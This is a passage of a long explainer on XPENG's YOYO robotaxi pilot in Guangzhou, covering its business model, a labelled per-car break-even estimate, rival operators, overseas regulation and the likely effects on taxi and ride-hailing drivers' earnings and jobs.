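- the streets, hours and weather in which the cars drove, and the dates of major software changes
- a crash rate for human drivers on the same streets

XPENG must already have most of this data if Guangzhou's entry requirements resemble Shantou's, which oblige companies to monitor their cars and reconstruct incidents. Guangzhou presumably sees some of it too. According to Toyo Keizai, the city lets a company remove the driver only after a record of safe, stable operation, and it would need data to judge that. But when Guangzhou published its best distance between takeovers for 2025, it did not name the car.

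It is unclear whether any Chinese rule requires XPENG to publish its safety data. According to reports on the permits and the new national standard, companies mostly have to keep records, pass tests and satisfy officials, which can make a car safer without giving the public a way to judge its safety. In the United States, a federal order in force since 2021 requires Waymo to report any physical contact with another vehicle, a person or property. Infobae counts 797 such reports in six months, many of which may be trivial. David Harkey, the president of the IIHS, thinks even the American system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

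XPENG could publish the figures without waiting for a rule to require it. At the October conference where he gave his L4 forecast, He Xiaopeng named the distance between collisions as one of three core measures for the next stage of automated driving, IT Home reported, but he didn't give XPENG's own figure.

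## How does XPENG plan to make money from YOYO, in China and abroad?

XPENG plans to sell robotaxis, and the software that drives them, to companies that will run the fleets. It would earn money from car sales, technology fees and a share of the fares. XPENG hasn't yet named a fleet operator that has agreed to buy any of the cars. He Xiaopeng expects each car in Guangzhou to cover its own costs as early as the second half of 2027. That is possible, but a YOYO would lose about 50 yuan a day, according to a rough estimate based on the GX's list price and a successful rival's fares.

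### Selling the cars and leaving the fleets to others

Monika lists XPENG's sources of income from YOYO as hardware sales, technology services and commission. If a taxi company in another Chinese city bought 200 YOYOs, it would pay XPENG for the cars and probably a regular fee for software updates and the cloud platform. The company's own staff would charge, clean and park the cars, and XPENG would get a share of each fare. XPENG hasn't published a price, a fee or a percentage.

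IT Home reports that He Xiaopeng promised partners a robotaxi business they could deploy 拎包 (roughly "with just a bag in hand"), a phrase usually used for furnished flats. Partners would still have to arrange a depot, chargers, staff and a local permit.

A robotaxi that earns fees for years after its sale would bring XPENG more high-margin income. In the third quarter of 2026, the company's gross margin, the share of sales left after the direct cost of what it sold, was 13.1% on vehicles and 67.1% on services and other income, according to *Xpeng-Aktie zieht an*, a German report on the results. The second category includes technical work for other companies.

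The plan also spares XPENG the cost of the fleet. At the GX's list price, 1,000 cars would cost 400 million yuan. XPENG (2026) reported 45.41 billion yuan in cash at the end of September, so it could afford them. But it is still losing money, and running taxis in dozens of cities would mean hiring thousands of people to do work it has never done.

CleanTechnica's *XPeng Serious About Robotaxis, Creates Distinct Division* reported in March that XPENG's new robotaxi unit would concentrate on operating driverless ride-hailing. XPENG's own contacts told the site that the unit would handle fleet deployment, service operations and partnerships. By July the company was saying that it wouldn't operate ride-hailing fleets itself. The plan may have changed, or XPENG may always have meant to run one service and sell the rest. Monika's wording, that XPENG won't directly manage *large* local fleets, doesn't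 rule out a small one in Guangzhou.

### Why does a supplier need a passenger brand?

XPENG has a brand, a booking app and a service in its home city. If it only wanted to sell robotaxis, it could have done so without these, as most taxi makers sell their vehicles without dealing with passengers.

The Guangzhou service is partly a sales demonstration. Before buying 200 cars, the taxi company will want to know how many rides each one completes in a day, how much cleaning it needs and how often someone has to rescue it. XPENG can't get these figures from a test track, but the demonstration period should provide them. XPENG told investors that from the fourth quarter it would build a "replicable product and service system" in Guangzhou to offer to partners in 2027.

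Running a service also reveals problems that driving tests miss. For example, if a passenger leaves a door open when getting out, the car can't leave until somebody closes it. It is better to find such problems before a partner buys a fleet.

XPENG's reasons for creating the brand are harder to explain. It may want partners to run their cars under the YOYO name, much as hotel chains put their names on buildings that other people own. A brand with its own app would also give XPENG some bargaining power, because it could send bookings to whichever fleet it liked. If passengers booked through a partner's app instead, the partner would control the customer relationship and could replace XPENG's cars with another company's.

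It is unclear whether partners will have to use the YOYO name, or who will run the Guangzhou cars once the trial ends. XPENG could hand the cars to a local taxi company and keep only the technical work, which would be a good test of whether the package works when another company operates it.

### What does Amap bring?

Amap is the only partner XPENG has named. In May, XPENG called it the "first global ecosystem partner" for the robotaxi's software development kit. TuttoTech describes a broader plan to rely on platforms such as Amap and on regional taxi operators. Amap would presumably bring the passengers, and the taxi operators would look after the cars.

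A new taxi service has few users, so its cars stand idle, and people who open the app find no car nearby and don't come back. Millions of people already use Amap for directions and to order cars. If YOYO were one of the choices there, it could get orders without first persuading people to install a new app.

However, Amap's ride-hailing service lists cars from many companies on one screen. If Ms Lin sees a YOYO six minutes away for 20 yuan and another company's robotaxi three minutes away for 16, XPENG's massaging seats will have to be worth the extra three minutes and 4 yuan to her. Amap also takes a commission, and it will be in a stronger position to negotiate the rate if most of YOYO's orders come through its platform.

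XPENG hasn't said any of this is agreed. The announced partnership concerns the software kit and doesn't commit Amap to buy cars, send YOYO a minimum number of passengers or exclude XPENG's rivals.

### One car's day

He Xiaopeng's forecast is about break-even per vehicle, meaning that one car's income covers that car's own costs, not counting XPENG's research and head office costs. He hasn't published his calculation, but Pony.ai has published enough about its own cars to make a rough one.

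*Pony.ai Achieves Gen-7 Robotaxi Unit Economics Breakeven in Shenzhen*, a company announcement, reports that in February 2026 each of the company's newest robotaxis in Shenzhen averaged 23 orders and 338 yuan in net revenue a day, or about 14.70 yuan an order. Pony.ai subtracts depreciation, charging, maintenance, remote operations, insurance, labour, parking and network costs from this revenue.

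The table gives the same kind of account for a YOYO. XPENG hasn't disclosed what the robotaxi costs, so the table uses the GX's list price of 399,800 yuan instead. Every figure except the published fares and list price is an assumption.

| Item | Yuan a day | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fares | +338 | 23 rides at 14.70 yuan, as for Pony.ai in Shenzhen |
| Platform commission | −34 | 10% of fares |
| Depreciation | −219 | GX list price over five years, with no resale value |
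| Electricity | −32 | 200 km a day, 20 kWh per 100 km, 0.80 yuan per kWh |
| Cleaning | −15 | One quick clean a day |
| Maintenance, parking and data | −25 | A round guess |
| Insurance | −30 | About 11,000 yuan a year |
| Remote staff | −34 | One person for every 20 cars, 12 hours a day |
| **Result** | **−51** | |

The car loses 51 yuan a day, or about 18,600 a year. This is close enough to zero that modest changes would close the gap. Any of these would do it:

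- 27 or 28 rides a day instead of 23
- about 2.50 yuan more per ride
- a car that costs about 307,000 yuan

XPENG could also close the gap without changing its operations, by spreading the cost of the car over eight years instead of five. Daily depreciation would then fall to 137 yuan, and the car would make 31 yuan a day. At 200 km a day, it would have driven about 584,000 km after eight years, which is high for a taxi but not implausible. A break-even claim is therefore hard to judge without knowing the assumed life of the car.

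Pony.ai's "net revenue" may already exclude platform commission. In that case the table deducts it twice, and the loss is only 17 yuan.

The table doesn't include the cost of a safety operator in the car. If an operator costs 10,000 yuan a month, including insurance and benefits, and works 176 hours, each hour costs about 57 yuan. Staffing the car for 12 hours a day would cost about 680 yuan, twice what the car takes in fares. Moving the operator from the driver's seat to the passenger seat doesn't reduce that cost, so XPENG can't break even until it runs cars with no staff on board.

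Remote staff are a smaller cost, provided each one can look after many cars. With one person for every three cars, the daily cost per car would rise from 34 yuan to about 227.

A robotaxi would break even at a vehicle cost of 307,000 yuan. That is about what an ordinary GX costs XPENG to build, if the car earns the company's average margin and its list price includes 13% value-added tax. The robotaxi's extra chip and backup systems would add to that cost. XPENG could therefore value its own Guangzhou cars at cost and report that they roughly break even, while a partner that paid the list price for the same car would lose money on it.

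The partner would also have to pay XPENG. If XPENG took 20% of the fares, the partner's loss would grow to almost 120 yuan a day, before any separate technology fee. The partner would then need about 36 rides a day to break even. At Shenzhen's fares, a car as expensive as the GX can't easily earn enough for a platform, a technology supplier and a fleet owner.

### A car made for the job

This makes YOYO-01, the customised model due in 2027, very important to the plan. IT Home reported in October that XPENG wanted a car better suited to the robotaxi business, and XPENG named it at AI Day in November. The company hasn't announced its price, size or seating.

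Depreciation is more than half of the costs in the table, so a cheaper car would help more than any other saving. A partner that pays 10% of fares to a platform and 20% to XPENG would break even if the car cost roughly 180,000 yuan, less than half of the GX's list price. XPENG already sells ordinary cars for less than that. To build a robotaxi at that price, it would have to add the computers and backup systems at little extra cost, and would probably have to leave out the zero-gravity seats.

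A purpose-built car could also save money on operations. Hard-wearing seats and a flat floor would be quicker to clean, and self-closing doors would mean the company doesn't have to send someone to shut a door left open.

XPENG's Chinese announcement says it will 发布 YOYO-01 in 2027, which can mean either unveiling the car or putting it on sale. If XPENG unveils it that autumn and fleets receive it in 2028, it will be too late to meet He Xiaopeng's forecast, and the GX will have to break even instead. Fleets look like the main customers, because MarketBeat reports that He presented the model alongside the plan to supply hardware and AI services to partners. However, the announcement also says the model is made for the "end market", which might suggest private buyers.

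### Does density matter more than fleet size?

According to IT Home, He Xiaopeng argues that break-even depends mainly on having enough cars in a given area, and less on total fleet size. He thinks a few hundred cars could be enough in a city with a small population.

The geometry supports him. If idle cars are spread at random, the average straight-line distance from a rider to the nearest one is 1/(2√*d*), where *d* is the number of idle cars per square kilometre. With 100 idle cars over 100 square km, *d* is 1 and the distance is 0.5 km. If the same cars cover 1,000 square km, *d* is 0.1 and the distance is about 1.6 km. XPENG would need 1,000 idle cars in that larger area to bring the distance back to 0.5 km.

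Roads aren't straight, so that extra kilometre is assumed to add about 1.4 km of driving to each pickup. Over 23 rides, the car would drive 32 km more without a passenger, which would take an hour and three quarters at 18.5 km/h, the average speed of automated vehicles in Guangzhou. In that time it could carry three or four more passengers. They would bring in roughly 40 yuan after commission and electricity, enough to cover most of the gap in the daily account.

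Only idle cars can pick up the next rider, though. If 70 of the 100 cars in the smaller area are carrying passengers, only 30 are idle, and the average distance to the nearest one rises to 0.9 km. Riders therefore wait longer as more cars fill up, unless the service adds cars.

A small fleet has to spread the cost of a control room over fewer cars, but this is a minor problem. If two people must be on duty for 12 hours a day, they cost about 1,360 yuan a day, or 68 yuan a car in a fleet of 20. In a fleet of 40, that falls to the 34 yuan in the table. Beyond that size, more cars need more staff, so the cost per car stops falling. Spreading the cost of depots and mechanics may take a somewhat larger fleet, but a few hundred cars should be plenty.

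The argument is weakest on demand, because XPENG needs enough passengers as well as a dense fleet to break even. A district that produces 2,300 orders a day can give 100 cars 23 orders each. With 200 cars, each would get 11 or 12, unless shorter waits attracted twice as many riders. Small cities will often have lower fares and fewer people per square kilometre who want a taxi.

This argument is a reason for XPENG to start small in Guangzhou. Its fleet of close to 100 cars could provide decent service in one busy area of perhaps 50 to 100 square km, but service would be poor if the cars were spread across the whole city.

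### How are Pony.ai, WeRide and Apollo Go doing?

XPENG will have to find those passengers in a city where two established companies already carry the public.

Pony.ai reported break-even per vehicle in Guangzhou in November 2025. *PONY AI Inc. Realized Gen-7 Robotaxi city-wide UE Breakeven* (2025) gives an average of 23 orders a day, but according to a footnote, this covers only the two weeks right after the new cars entered commercial service, when people may have been trying them out of curiosity. The Shenzhen result three months later is more convincing because it covers a full month, although that month included the Chinese New Year holiday, when orders rose to 26 a day.

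Pony.ai has since greatly expanded its operating area in Guangzhou, joining its separate zones in the city centre and Nansha into one area of more than 1,000 square km, according to am730's *小馬智行第三季業績 股東應佔虧損按年跌14%*. By the end of September 2026 it had 2,768 robotaxis across all its cities and aimed to have 3,500 by the end of the year. It is unclear how many are in Guangzhou, or whether the cars there still break even over the larger area.

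Pony.ai hasn't given a price for its car in these announcements, but it has reported that the parts for its newest driving system cost 70% less than those for the previous one. It planned to cut that cost by another 20% for cars built in 2026. wallstreet-online's *75 % mehr Umsatz* reports that insurance premiums for these cars fell by 19%. Insurers see the claims, so this is some independent evidence that the cars are becoming cheaper to insure.

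Pony.ai as a whole still loses money. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $44.6 million and an operating loss of $68.7 million. For 2025, Caixin Global (2026) reports 116 million yuan in robotaxi revenue and an adjusted net loss of 1.2 billion yuan. If each car made a surplus of 50 yuan a day, Pony.ai would need about 66,000 cars to cover that loss.

XPENG has an advantage over Pony.ai because it can spread much of its research costs over the hundreds of thousands of ordinary cars it sells each year, while Pony.ai has to recover most of its own from robotaxis and lorries.

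WeRide had more than 300 robotaxis in Guangzhou in October 2025, according to its *Global Expansion Accelerates* (2025). It ran a 24-hour service, with no staff in the cars, across more than 150 square km of Huangpu District. Each car completed up to 25 trips a day, and the company acknowledged that promotional offers had helped.

WeRide's *WRD 3.0 Becomes China’s First Four-Time Urban Intelligent Driving Champion* (2026) gives a lower average for the first quarter of 2026, just over 17 orders per car per day, rising to 28 at peak periods. With 17 rides a day, the YOYO in the table would lose about 120 yuan daily. WeRide had about 1,000 robotaxis in China by the end of April. It made an operating loss of 431 million yuan in the first quarter on revenue of 114.1 million.

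**Apollo Go**, Baidu's service, is the hardest to assess. In its third-quarter results, Baidu (2026) reports that Apollo Go has reached 30 cities and drove about 34 million km in automated mode during the quarter. At 200 km per car per day, that would take about 1,850 cars. The robotaxi section of the results has no fleet size, fares, total number of rides or claim of break-even. Baidu highlights Shenzhen, where rides with nobody on board rose by about 170% in a quarter, but gives no figures for Guangzhou.

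| Company | In Guangzhou | Whole robotaxi fleet | Orders per car per day | Break-even per vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai | Area of over 1,000 square km, November 2026 | 2,768, September 2026 | 23 in Guangzhou, November 2025; 23 in Shenzhen, February 2026 | Reported in both cities |
| WeRide | Over 300 cars, October 2025 | About 1,300, April 2026 | Just over 17, early 2026 | Reported for Abu Dhabi |
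| Apollo Go | No recent figure | No recent figure | No recent figure | No recent figure |
| XPENG YOYO | Close to 100 cars, late 2026 | The same cars | Not disclosed | Forecast for the second half of 2027 at the earliest |

Pony.ai and WeRide also compete for the partners that XPENG wants. Pony.ai has agreements with two Chinese companies, Xihu Group and Sunlight Mobility, under what it calls an "asset-light" model, and it says a growing number of third parties are willing to pay for fleets. This helps XPENG because it suggests that customers exist. But Pony.ai can show a taxi company a year of results from a driverless service, and XPENG has none.

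### Can YOYO break even in 2027?

To break even, XPENG would need about 50 times as many rides per car as its employee tests produced over the summer, assuming the whole fleet took part in those tests. It hasn't yet shown that it can attract enough riders.

Pony.ai's experience in Shenzhen is the best guide to the timing. It began charging for rides there without an employee on board in March 2025 and reported breaking even 11 months later, in February 2026. It did so after introducing a cheaper car, expanding its service area from 21.7 to 167.4 square km and spending years learning the business in other cities. If XPENG removed the last employee from its cars in January 2027 and progressed as quickly, it would break even around the end of that year. If it did so in summer 2027, it would not break even until well into 2028.

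He Xiaopeng's wording allows for this, since he gave the second half of 2027 as the earliest date. XPENG could plausibly announce by December 2027 that its cars in one busy district broke even for a few weeks. It looks unlikely to break even for a full year across several hundred cars before late 2028.

Even if YOYO succeeds, it would bring in very little at first. A hundred cars each earning 338 yuan a day would bring in about 12 million yuan a year, while XPENG's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was 24.28 billion yuan. Selling 1,000 robotaxis at the GX's list price would add less than 2% to that quarter's revenue. For the next two years, YOYO's main financial value to XPENG will probably be its effect on the company's reputation and share price.

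### Why go abroad so early?

The main reason is higher fares. WeRide's finance chief has said a robotaxi abroad making 25 trips a day can bring in more than $90,000 a year, according to Barchart's *This Under-$10 Stock Just Reported a 700% Surge in Robotaxi Revenue*. That is nearly $10 a trip, more than four times what Pony.ai collects in Shenzhen. WeRide sells cars to its foreign partners, charges an annual licence fee and takes a commission, which is almost exactly XPENG's plan. If XPENG took 30% of the fares, it would earn nearly $30,000 a year from each car.

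Those prices bring in enough money for several companies to share. Barchart also reports that WeRide puts the break-even point in Abu Dhabi at 12 trips a day per car, about half the number Pony.ai's cars were completing when they broke even in China.

Global Times cites a Goldman Sachs Research forecast that the world's robotaxi market will reach about $415 billion in 2035, with 6 million cars. That is nearly $190 per car per day, compared with about $50 for Pony.ai in Shenzhen. Unless Chinese fares rise steeply, most of that revenue would have to come from richer countries.

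XPENG's plans abroad are still vague. Brian Gu told CNA that the company hopes to start pilots in "select global cities" in 2027, and that larger commercial services could follow worldwide two or three years later. He didn't name the cities. In July, XPENG said it was exploring partnerships in Europe, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. At the Paris Motor Show in October, He Xiaopeng said XPENG was talking to several European mobility platforms. Tesla Mag points out that the company named no platform, country or date.

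The most obvious ride-hailing partners for XPENG already have robotaxi suppliers. Uber works with WeRide in Abu Dhabi and with Apollo Go in Dubai, and it owns shares in Pony.ai. Baidu is testing in London with both Uber and Lyft. Grab, the largest ride-hailing company in Southeast Asia, runs a public service with WeRide in Singapore. These platforms could still add XPENG, because a platform with three suppliers can bargain for better terms than a platform with one, but XPENG will have to offer something the other suppliers don't.

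XPENG's best offer may be its ordinary car business. It delivered more than 13,000 cars outside China in October 2026 and expects to have more than 1,000 stores abroad by the end of 2027. When a robotaxi's door handle breaks, XPENG will have a workshop and a spare handle in places where a software company would have to find a contractor.

A pilot in 2027 would probably be small. Pony.ai launched its service in Zagreb, Croatia, on 8 April 2026 and in September began test rides with only invited passengers on board. Asianet Newsable's *Why Is PONY Stock Rising In Pre-Market?* reports that by the end of October its cars there had covered more than 200,000 km and completed several thousand trips. Five cars driving 200 km a day would cover about that distance in that time, and the trips average a few dozen a day at most. A company learns about local roads and officials from a pilot like this but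 earns almost nothing.

### What would a foreign pilot have to clear?

XPENG's Guangzhou permits aren't valid abroad, where it would have to satisfy three kinds of rules. Germany, where the company has already tested its L2 software, is a useful example.

A GX would first need the approval that any new model needs before sale in the European Union, which covers things such as brakes, lights and crash protection. Its automated driving system would need approval too. The EU has had rules for this since 2022, and German law has allowed L4 cars in approved areas since 2021. For a first pilot, XPENG would more likely apply for a German testing permit, which is meant for systems still in development and requires someone to supervise them.

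XPENG expects its first EU approvals for automated features in 2027, but these cover driver assistance in cities and wouldn't allow a robotaxi to carry passengers without a driver. Even approval for L2 driver assistance is spreading slowly. Tesla Mag notes that only about ten European states have authorised Tesla's supervised system.

The service also needs permits. In Germany, regular L4 operation requires a federal authority to approve the vehicle and state authorities to approve the area where it will drive. The operator must also have a qualified person who can supervise the car remotely and deactivate it. Carrying paying passengers requires a separate licence under passenger transport law. A local taxi company may already have that licence and will know the officials who issue it, so XPENG's partner model makes more sense abroad than in China.

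Data protection could be the hardest part of operating in Europe. A robotaxi's seven or so cameras film faces and number plates, which European privacy law treats as personal data. XPENG would need a legal basis for collecting the footage, and further safeguards before sending any of it to China. In 2025 Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok 530 million euros in a case about transfers of European users' data to China.

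The rules would affect both remote supervision and training. If a car gets stuck in Hamburg and an employee in Guangzhou looks through its cameras, the video has left the EU. XPENG would probably have to put its remote staff and computers in Europe, so it couldn't use cheaper Chinese staff to supervise European cars. Engineers in China would also need footage of German streets to improve the model. China also restricts exports of detailed road data, which could make it difficult to share Guangzhou recordings with a foreign partner.

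In Britain and Singapore, XPENG's robotaxis would have to drive on the left, and MarketBeat reports that the company is still developing the ability to move between left- and right-hand-drive markets. The United States is effectively closed because a rule issued in January 2025 bars automated-driving software from companies with close ties to China, starting with model year 2027 cars.

A Gulf city looks like an easier place to start. Fares are high, and WeRide's permit in Abu Dhabi and Apollo Go's service in Dubai show that local authorities will license Chinese robotaxis to run without staff on board. But XPENG would arrive after both companies, and its car has yet to complete a paid ride in China without staff on board.

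## What could it mean for taxi and ride-hailing drivers?

YOYO's pilot, with close to 100 cars, can have almost no effect on what drivers earn in Guangzhou, where the city has issued nearly 370,000 ride-hailing driver licences. Several thousand robotaxis would affect earnings much more, because Guangzhou already has more drivers than work. The best evidence on larger fleets comes from Wuhan, where a study found that robotaxis cut taxi drivers' daily income by about a tenth.

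### Guangzhou's drivers

Mr Liu, a taxi driver for over ten years, told Southern Metropolis Daily that he works about 14 hours a day, takes in a little over 500 yuan a day and rents his car for 6,550 yuan a month (*市场占比跌破两成，广州传统出租车承压转型之路在何方*, 2026). If he works 30 days a month, he has about 8,450 yuan left before paying for electricity, or about 20 yuan an hour.

The same article gives the city transport bureau's figures for the second half of 2025, the latest available, and compares them with 2021.

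| | Taxis, 2021 | Taxis, 2025 | Ride-hailing, 2021 | Ride-hailing, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 37,545 working | 25,512 working | Not given | 369,077 licensed |
| Cars | Over 21,500 | 12,510 | About 120,000 | 217,888 |
| Trips per car per day | 27.59 | 20.87 | 15.16 | 13.38 |
| Takings per car per day, in yuan | 758 | 575 | 419 (busier cars) | 428 (busier cars) |

The "busier cars" are those with at least ten orders a day. Guangzhou had just over 60,000 of them in late 2025, so many of the 369,077 licence holders must drive part-time or not at all.

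Taxi revenue fell by 24% in four years, and robotaxis can explain very little of the drop. Fan Weixian, who runs the province's public-transport association, mainly blames ride-hailing, but also the expanding metro and electric bikes. The transport bureau has repeatedly warned newcomers that the market is close to saturation.

Other cities have the same problem. China had issued 7.48 million ride-hailing driver licences by October 2024, 159% more than in 2020, according to HK01's *高德打車遭約談*. Monthly orders had risen by about 38%, so the number of orders per licence had fallen by roughly half. In Zhuhai, near Guangzhou, officials warned that a full-time driver needed ten hours online to take in 300 yuan a day and was left with about 4,000 yuan a month after costs.

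In a survey of 5,417 ride-hailing drivers across 13 provinces, 77% had turned to the work after becoming unemployed, according to a Lianhe Zaobao article carried by HK01, *內地網約車供給飽和 騎手過剩* (2026). Their average age was about 40 and their average income was 7,623 yuan a month. If they lose this work to robotaxis too, it's hard to see what they would do next.

### How many robotaxis would it take?

Ride-hailing cars in Guangzhou carried 2.67 million passengers a day in 2025. That would be roughly 1.34 million trips a day, assuming about two passengers per trip, as the city's taxi figures imply.

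If each of XPENG's 100 cars completed 23 rides a day, as Pony.ai's do, the pilot would provide 2,300 of those trips, or less than 0.2%. Around 170 average ride-hailing cars provide as many. XPENG's actual effect is surely smaller, since its cars completed far fewer rides than that in the summer's employee tests.

Robotaxis would have to complete about 67,000 rides a day to carry 5% of the trips. That would take 2,900 cars at 23 rides each per day, or 3,900 at about 17, the figure WeRide reported early in 2026. Either fleet would complete as many rides as about 5,000 average ride-hailing cars.

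If the loss were spread evenly, a typical car would go from 13.4 orders a day to 12.7. KrASIA reports a larger drop in Guangzhou between December 2023 and May 2024, when the daily average fell from 14.21 orders to 12.22 as more drivers joined.

But drivers have fixed costs. If Mr Liu's takings fell by 5%, he would lose about 750 yuan a month and still owe the same rent, so the money he keeps would fall by about 9%. Drivers who work mainly in Nansha or Huangpu, where robotaxis have run for years, would probably lose more than those who work in districts robotaxis can't enter.

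Guangzhou could plausibly reach 5% within a few years. Its draft target is 10,000 automated vehicles in service by 2027. If all of them were robotaxis, they would cover about 17% of ride-hailing trips, but not all of them will be. Goldman Sachs expects more than 700,000 robotaxis in Chinese cities within five years, or 12% of ride-hailing, according to *China wants more robots but not fewer workers*, an Economist article in The Straits Times. For Guangzhou, 12% would mean about 7,000 cars.

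Current numbers are far lower. OnTime (2026), a ride-hailing company that has made robotaxis a priority, had just over 550 of them in August across parts of Guangzhou, Shenzhen and Hengqin, an area next to Macau. If each gave 23 rides a day, they would account for little more than 1% of the company's million daily orders.

### What happened in Wuhan?

Wuhan has had one of the world's largest robotaxi fleets since 2024, when Baidu's Apollo Go planned to have 1,000 cars there by the end of that year. South China Morning Post's *In Wuhan, driverless taxis offer a peek into the future* called the fleet "tiny" compared with the city's 18,000 licensed taxis and tens of thousands of ride-hailing cars.

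Drivers protested that year anyway. Censors quickly removed news of the protests, so it is unclear how many took part, according to the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, citing the Guardian. City officials then told Baidu to stop publicising its robotaxi figures. In late 2024 regulators stopped approving new permits for several months to calm the public and resumed early in 2025, according to *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Drivers had therefore slowed the industry about 18 months before the March 2026 stoppage led to a second freeze.

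The strongest evidence on earnings comes from Yu et al., who collected more than 200,000 daily observations of Wuhan taxi drivers and their income. They used a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in income among drivers affected by robotaxis with the change among similar drivers who weren't. If both groups' takings fell by 5% because the economy was weak, for example, the estimated effect of robotaxis would not include that fall.

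One study found that Apollo Go's arrival reduced drivers' average daily income by 10.9% in the short run. In a separate survey, drivers linked robotaxis to longer hours, more stress, lower job satisfaction and a greater wish to quit.

A fall of 10.9% is large for a fleet of that size. A thousand robotaxis would be perhaps 2% of Wuhan's cars for hire, so they could hardly take a tenth of all trips. The result is more plausible if the robotaxis worked in the same areas as the drivers in the study, or if their low introductory fares attracted unusually many passengers. The estimate also depends on the two groups of drivers being alike in other ways. If many new ride-hailing cars entered the robotaxi districts at the same time, the method would wrongly attribute their effect to Apollo Go.

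Individual drivers report larger losses. According to the Greek news site Newsbeast, which also retells the Guardian's report, a taxi driver surnamed Yao said his earnings had fallen by about 40% since Apollo Go began in 2022. He said they rose again when Baidu withdrew the cars after the March stoppage. The recovery is what one would expect if robotaxis had been taking his passengers. But Yao is one driver, and the 24% fall in Guangzhou shows how much a taxi driver could lose over those years for other reasons.

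*China's workers losing jobs due to rapid AI rollout* (2026), another summary of the same report, goes further, stating that drivers in Wuhan lost their jobs and got them back when the robotaxis left. This seems to exaggerate Yao's account, which described a loss of income. Ride-hailing drivers are rarely dismissed. They get fewer orders, work longer to make up for it and eventually give up, so unemployment figures may miss much of the harm. Chinese courts have recently awarded compensation to office workers whose employers replaced them with AI, but a driver who receives fewer orders has no dismissal to challenge.

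### Do drivers in American cities earn less?

Gridwise, which collects earnings data from American ride-hailing drivers, has published figures that seem mixed. The Rideshare Guy, a newsletter for drivers, reported Gridwise's earlier finding that hourly pay had fallen 3.8% to 6.9% in a year in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Phoenix, but had risen 1% in places without robotaxis.

Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* covers those four cities and Atlanta from spring 2024 to spring 2026, and its results look much better for drivers. The share of the fare that platforms keep fell by 17.6% in the five cities but rose by 6.9% nationwide. In San Francisco, the median price passengers paid stayed at $16.95, while the platform's fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64 a trip and drivers earned 16% more per quarter. Across the five cities, bonuses and incentives together rose from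 $0.91 to $1.61 a trip.

Both sets of figures could be right. Quartz reports that drivers in these cities earn slightly more per ride but complete fewer rides, so they have to work longer for the same pay. Average quarterly earnings can also rise because people who drove only a few hours a week have quit.

Platforms may be paying more to keep drivers from leaving while they still need them. Gridwise acknowledges that its comparison can't separate the effect of robotaxis from everything else that changed in those cities. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than the Wuhan study, although it covers a larger area.

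Chinese platforms also have much less reason than American ones to compete for drivers. In a city with 369,077 licence holders and too few orders, a platform can easily replace a driver who leaves.

The effect on drivers depends largely on how a platform divides trips between them and the robotaxis. UCLA Anderson Review describes research suggesting that adding automated cars to a ride-hailing fleet need not harm drivers, and might help them, if the platform dispatches the cars well. If Amap, XPENG's first partner, sent a YOYO only when no human driver was nearby, passengers would wait less and might order more often, and Mr Liu's colleagues would lose little. If it instead gave the robotaxis all the short, well-paid trips in the city centre, drivers would be left with the long trips to the suburbs and the empty drive back.

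Amap's record with drivers isn't encouraging. HK01 reports that regulators summoned its ride-hailing business over practices that included pushing down fares, and told it to make sure drivers earned a reasonable income. Amap promised to fix the problems.

### What jobs does a robotaxi service create?

Besides driving, drivers clean and charge the car, notice worn tyres and help passengers with their bags. In GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025), Leah Kaplan, who worked on a George Washington University study of these tasks, said it was easy to forget "all the other pieces that the driver was providing". A robotaxi company has to pay somebody else to do most of this work.

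The Star's *Robotaxis are picking up pace* (2024) reports that Apollo Go expected to create jobs in monitoring, testing and data analysis, though it is unclear how many. XPENG hasn't published its ratio of cars to remote staff, which matters most to the total number of jobs.

The table below estimates the jobs in a fleet of 2,900 cars, enough for 5% of Guangzhou's ride-hailing trips. The staffing levels are all assumptions. In this estimate, the cars run 12 hours a day and each employee works 176 hours a month.

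| Work | Assumption | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Remote supervision and help | One person on duty for every 20 cars | 300 |
| Cleaning | 15 minutes per car per day | 125 |
| Charging | 10 minutes per car per day to plug in and unplug | 85 |
| Maintenance and rescuing stranded cars | One employee for every 25 cars | 115 |
| **Total** | | **625** |

Those 2,900 robotaxis would do the work of about 5,000 ordinary cars and create roughly one job for every eight ordinary cars' worth of driving. With one remote employee for every three robotaxis, the total would rise to about 2,300 jobs, but the service would then struggle to make money. Robotaxis become profitable mainly by employing fewer people per car, so each YOYO car will support fewer jobs as the business becomes more successful.

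The pilot may be an exception. If all 100 cars ran 12 hours a day with a safety operator on board, XPENG would need about 200 operators, while the robotaxis could replace the work of about 170 average ride-hailing cars. But XPENG plans to remove the operators in 2027.

It also isn't clear that displaced drivers would get the new jobs. A driver with 20 years' experience could learn to clean and charge cars in a day, but the work would probably pay less. Remote supervision suits drivers better because it draws on their judgement of traffic. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, is retraining couriers to load drones and monitor their flights. But that team has only 200 people, according to The Economist's article, in a country whose platforms have about 22 million drivers and couriers.

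### Will robotaxis replace drivers or work alongside them?

Robotaxi companies say their cars will add to existing transport. Apollo Go said in 2024 that its fleet "complements, rather than replaces" other ways of getting around. Langley reports in the Financial Times article *Shenzhen's shift into robotaxis leaves drivers by the wayside* that Pony.ai has made much the same argument about its cars, and says it doesn't intend to replace human drivers suddenly or wholesale.

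Robotaxis may bring in some passengers who would otherwise have stayed at home or taken the metro, but the companies' finances depend on replacing drivers. In 2024 Haitong International, a securities firm, estimated that a cheaper Apollo Go car could make a profit of nearly $16,000 a year, according to a Reuters report carried by Business Reporter. An ordinary ride-hailing car earned about $15,000 for its driver and platform combined, and most of the robotaxi's profit would be money that used to go to drivers as wages.

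Passengers could get part of that money through lower fares. A passenger named Hu told Fortune (2024) that he would use Wuhan's robotaxis regularly if they stayed cheap, though he thought governments should worry about taxi drivers losing their jobs. Two years later, Langley found that robotaxis in Shenzhen cost less than traditional taxis but more than the cheapest ride-hailing service.

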